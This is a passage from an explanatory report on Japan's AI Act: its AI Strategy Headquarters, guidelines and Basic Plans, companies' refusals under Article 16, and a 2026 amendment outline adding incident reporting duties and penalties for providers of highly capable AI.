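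Both committees were concerned that most generative AI services used in Japan came from abroad and that their Japanese output had shortcomings. They wanted government and industry to develop services based on Japanese-language models and to prepare the necessary data. They also asked for enough public and private investment in research and specialists, but didn't name a sum. The upper house committee also wanted support for taking Japanese AI technology and models to foreign markets.

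Because more AI requires more computing, the upper house committee asked the government to plan data centres around the electricity supply and reduce their environmental impact. It also wanted operators to inform residents and local governments properly about blocked sunlight and waste heat.

Several requests concerned how the government would work. One was that companies that report under the Hiroshima AI Process should not have to give the same information again under Japanese law. Others were that the AI Strategy Headquarters should overcome divisions between ministries and recruit AI specialists from the private sector to its secretariat. Both committees also wanted the government to soon set up a panel of outside experts to advise the Headquarters, with varied members, including people who understood AI's ethical, legal and social problems. They did not reserve a seat for artists or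 authors, whom the earlier panels had left out.

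## What does the AI Strategy Headquarters do, and what has it done so far?

The AI Strategy Headquarters was established on 1 September 2025, when the rest of the Act took effect. It consists of the whole cabinet, with the prime minister as head and the chief cabinet secretary and a minister in charge of AI strategy as deputies.

Article 20 gives the headquarters two tasks. The first is to draft the AI Basic Plan and promote its implementation, which the Act's drafters took to mean following up on each ministry's work. The second is to plan and coordinate other important AI measures. Under Article 18, the prime minister takes the draft plan to the cabinet for a decision and then publishes it, and does the same for any later change. Cabinet approval is unlikely to add much scrutiny, since the same ministers sit in both bodies, but it commits the whole government to the plan.

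Article 25, as translated by Japanese Law Translation, lets the Headquarters "request" materials, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. It may also "ask for" cooperation from anyone else if it finds this "particularly necessary". The Act sets no penalty for refusing either request. A ministry would still find it hard to refuse a body that includes its own minister and the prime minister, but a company is under no such pressure. The drafters' notes of January 2025 give hearings with outside experts as an example of the cooperation the Headquarters might ask for. To get information from companies, the government relies mainly on Articles 7 and 16.

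### Why a statute, and why the Cabinet Office?

Before the Act, ministers could already discuss AI in an innovation council, which the chief cabinet secretary chairs and all ministers belong to. The AI Strategy Council advised it. The Act created the AI Strategy Headquarters, made the prime minister its chair, limited its work to AI and wrote its powers into law. The innovation council still exists, and a chart in the Cabinet Office's July 2026 slides shows it beside the Headquarters.

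The drafters wanted a statute largely because the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation and the Digital Society Promotion Council each handled part of AI policy and had their own basis in law. The drafters argued that neither council could cover the whole field, and that a statute would make clear that the new Headquarters was in charge.

The drafters also had to choose who would staff the headquarters. They preferred the Cabinet Office to the Cabinet Secretariat, which works directly for the prime minister and the cabinet, because AI was a specialised and permanent subject. They pointed out that a 2015 law had moved the staff for intellectual property, ocean and space policy from the Secretariat to the Cabinet Office for a similar reason. They ruled out a single ministry because the work involved at least five parts of government, including the Digital Agency and the national security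 staff.

Within the Cabinet Office, the job went to the science, technology and innovation secretariat, which had drafted the bill. The drafters explained that AI policy was, for the time being, largely about promoting research and development. That description has become less accurate, because the secretariat now also supports the group preparing penalties for AI companies. One office is therefore responsible for both promoting the industry and designing its regulation.

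Two committees of officials do much of the coordination below the ministers. The minister in charge of AI strategy chairs a committee of bureau chiefs from every ministry, and a senior Cabinet Office official chairs a committee of division heads.

### Ministers and experts

Three ministers have been in charge of AI strategy since the Headquarters began. Minoru Kiuchi, who had taken the bill through the Diet, still held the post when the Headquarters' expert panel first met on 19 September 2025. Kimi Onoda succeeded him when Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October, and attended the panel's second meeting on 4 November. By 10 November 2026, after a cabinet reshuffle in September, the minister was Toshiharu Furukawa, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report on the review of the Act. Furukawa is also digital minister, so the head of the Digital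 Agency now holds the AI portfolio, although the Act still leaves the staff work to the Cabinet Office.

Both Diet committees had asked the government to set up a diverse expert panel soon, and the government did so within three weeks. Yutaka Matsuo, who had chaired the 2024 panels, became its chair. The 16 members came mainly from universities, law firms and companies. Yuka Kakinuma, the consumer representative on the earlier study group, was not among them, and no organisation of artists or authors was represented.

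Yohei Sadoshima, whose company Cork represents manga artists, was the member closest to the arts. At the panel's meeting on 9 April 2026, he asked the government to consider creators who work with AI as well as those who want protection from it. He said that people who made art with AI risked criticism in Japan and had fewer opportunities than those abroad. Many artists who answered the 2025 consultation had the opposite concern.

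### The guidelines of December 2025

On 19 December 2025, the Headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 requires. They apply to everyone involved with AI and rely on voluntary effort. The Cabinet Office's slides list ten elements of proper development and use: a human-centred approach, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation.

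Under the guidelines, companies and research institutions should set up internal systems for managing AI risks, be transparent enough to earn trust, use technical means to make AI sufficiently safe, and show consideration for data holders. Public bodies should lead by using AI themselves and account for how they use it, and citizens should learn to use it responsibly.

This list includes transparency, a word the drafters had removed from Article 13 in January 2025. The request to consider data holders also relates to the artists' main complaint. But a developer can consider data holders' interests without asking for their consent or publishing its training data, and the slides don't list either as a requirement.

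### Two Basic Plans in seven months

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, four days after the guidelines. The plan included strengthening the AI Safety Institute. The government planned to roughly double the institute's staff, using its British counterpart as a benchmark. By April 2026, Onoda could also cite a trial of an AI system called Gennai for civil servants, work on public and private investment, and a call for comments on rules that obstruct the use of AI.

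The expert panel was already discussing a revision by then, because the technology was changing quickly. The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026 and intends to revise it every year for now. The plan has four headings: using AI, creating it, making it more trustworthy and working alongside it.

Much of the new plan responds to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks by themselves to reach a goal. The government wants organisations to rethink how they work and make decisions, assuming that such systems are available. It also wants Japan to concentrate on "vertical AI", which is specialised for one industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots and vehicles. The slides include the example of a corporate lending system that MUFG Bank and the Japanese developer Sakana AI are testing. The government hopes that specialised models can use Japanese companies' practical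 knowledge without having to match the largest American models in every field.

The plan takes up several requests from the supplementary resolutions. It includes research on how AI affects jobs, support for models that reflect Japanese culture, a stable electricity supply for computing, and constant review of the Act. It also provides for transparency that helps protect and use intellectual property.

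The government has been less specific about how to measure success. At the April meeting, Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, proposed getting AI established in half of all companies, including small ones. Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute, wanted a hierarchy of goals and indicators for investment. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC urged caution in setting numbers because businesses were at very different stages. The July summary of the plan promises suitable benchmarks but gives none.

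The available figures on AI use do not show whether the plans are working. In the communications ministry's surveys, 9% of people in Japan used generative AI in 2023, and 27% had used it by 2024. Both surveys predate the Act, and the second may include people who tried AI only once. A Microsoft estimate, also in the slides, puts use at 22.5% of the population in early 2026. Japan ranked 48th, but its growth since the first half of 2025 was the third fastest of any country measured. The slides link this growth to better Japanese-language models. The Act may have had too little time to contribute much to those models.

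Microsoft's estimate also casts doubt on a comparison the Cabinet Office used to promote the bill. Microsoft puts China at 16.4%, below Japan, while the ministry's 2023 survey put China at 56%. The two sources measure use differently, so the gap between Japan and other countries depends heavily on the method.

### Has the government used Article 16?

The government has carried out investigations under Article 16, and some companies have refused to help. Officials disclosed this in a draft outline for amending the Act, dated 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞 noted that they did not name the companies or the investigations, so it is unclear whether the refusals were related to the government's inquiry in early 2026 into sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

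The disclosure matters because the panels had relied on the duty to cooperate, and companies evidently did not cooperate in at least a few cases. But we cannot tell whether refusal was common without knowing how many companies the government approached or what it asked them. A company that ignores a general questionnaire might still answer questions about a serious accident.

Experts had raised doubts about Article 16 before this. At the April meeting, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, described it as a voluntary way of gathering information. He said the government would have to make its guidance more effective as AI becomes part of society's infrastructure. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer (not the Okada who heads ABEJA), thought the government could do more with the existing law. He wanted it to use its investigative powers quickly against malicious infringement of rights,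 while helping willing copyright holders license their works to AI companies.

### How the amendment came about

In October 2026 the government set up a seven-member working group under the expert panel to review the legal system for AI. The constitutional scholar George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs it, and Ikegai, Naganuma and both Okadas are members. The government was worried that highly capable AI might endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behavior.

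At the group's first meeting, on 28 October, one member said that information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and not in others. Another pointed out that the article assumes an infringement has already occurred, and asked whether the government could demand a report when there was only a danger of infringement. The article assumes this because the drafters changed its wording in January 2025. A member also noted that laws for particular industries mostly govern the use of AI, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

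Other members did not want the AI law to cover risks that privacy law or industry rules could handle, and they feared that companies unsure whether a duty applied to them would hold back. Some worried that rules the government could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese companies. The group also discussed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If nobody knows who developed such a model, it may be hard to find a company to hold responsible.

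The secretariat responded by classifying AI by capability and type of risk. It proposed new legal duties only for highly capable AI that poses certain grave risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else.

On 11 November the group heard from six companies. Their positions did not simply divide between regulation and freedom:

- Anthropic said that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It supported binding rules and government oversight for the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months.
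- Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that companies must meet before offering a model. It wanted to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan.
- SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group, wanted rules that worked equally well for services from abroad, and limits on how much confidential information companies must hand over.

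NTT, Sakana AI and OpenAI also took part. According to a Kyodo News report from the time, carried by the Chinese site IT之家, the aim was to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to talk to the government. Officials planned to publish an overall proposal by the end of the year.

### What the amendment would change

The working group discussed an outline of the bill on 27 November. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A longer version of the story in Tuoi Tre News (2026) also mentions duties to report serious incidents, powers to make recommendations and issue orders, and punishment for companies that disobey those orders. The 18 November draft explains the reasons for these measures in more detail.

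| | Act in force | Amendment as outlined in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Voluntary guidelines | Legal duty for providers of highly capable AI |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty to report | Duty to report, and power to demand further reports |
| Government response | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
| Refusal to comply | No penalty | Penalties |
| AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned in the Act | Larger role set out in law |

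The duties would cover AI that could play a central part in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI whose unexpected behaviour could seriously disrupt society. Kyodo's report on the later outline, again in IT之家's version, also lists loss of control among the threats behind the bill. The amendment would begin to fill the one gap in the panels' table of risks and statutes.

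The officials call the penalties "indirect". The government would first demand a report from a company or tell it what to improve, and could punish it for failing to respond. Poor safeguards alone would not be an offence. The process gives companies a chance to correct mistakes, and the state does not have to define every unsafe practice in advance. The need to do so was one of the panels' objections to penalties. The weakness is that a model could cause a disaster before the government has told its provider to do anything, and the provider would then face no penalty under this law for poor safeguards alone. At the first meeting, members had raised emergency orders and direct penalties as possible subjects for discussion.

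However, the government could gather information both when grave harm seemed likely and after it had occurred. This restored the condition that the drafters had dropped from Article 16.

The law would cover foreign services if people in Japan used them to a certain extent, but the draft does not specify how many users that means or how capable a model must be. The EU presumes that general-purpose models pose a systemic risk if their training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, while California and some other US states set the threshold for "frontier" models at 10<sup>26</sup>. One member of the working group objected that developers will need less computing for the same abilities in future, so Japan should also test what models can do. The AI Safety Institute already evaluates models, so it would have an obvious role in this testing. Companies that only build another firm's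 model into their own products would probably have lighter duties than the model's provider.

The size of the penalties remains uncertain because neither the 18 November draft nor Jiji's report gives figures. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for disobeying orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. If the reported fine is right, the maximum would be lower than the $1 million in the American state laws and far below the EU's €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A large AI company could easily afford that, but inspections, the publicity of an official order and the risk of prison might worry its managers more.

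The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. Takaichi had already told an international conference on AI security on 9 November that Japan would review the Act and related rules.

### Was it right to start with cooperation?

Critics call the Act too weak because companies can ignore the government without consequences. The refusals under Article 16 support this criticism, as does the fact that the government outlined penalties less than 15 months after the Act took full effect.

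Defenders of a cooperative start can point to the same timetable. The study group member who wanted a flexible start had expected a next stage, and the review clause allowed for one. The government now knows more about where voluntary cooperation fails and can propose duties for a small group of companies. If it had insisted on penalties in 2025, it might have regulated more kinds of AI less precisely, or taken longer to agree on a law. Naganuma also told the expert panel in April that companies were already improving their practices, and that new reporting rules should not duplicate those for cybersecurity.

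Waiting is harder to justify for problems the panels already knew about, such as loss of control and foreign companies that might not comply. The government could have included a narrow duty to report serious incidents from the start, and would then have had better information when AI-enabled cyberattacks increased.

The officials give two reasons for the amendment, that some companies did not cooperate and that the risks from advanced AI have grown. Only the lack of cooperation is evidence against the original design, and the amendment addresses it less fully than the growing risks. The new duties would apply only to highly capable AI and a few grave risks, and the draft leaves other problems to existing laws and guidelines. A company that refused to answer an Article 16 inquiry about sexual deepfakes or copyright would therefore probably still face no penalty under the Act.
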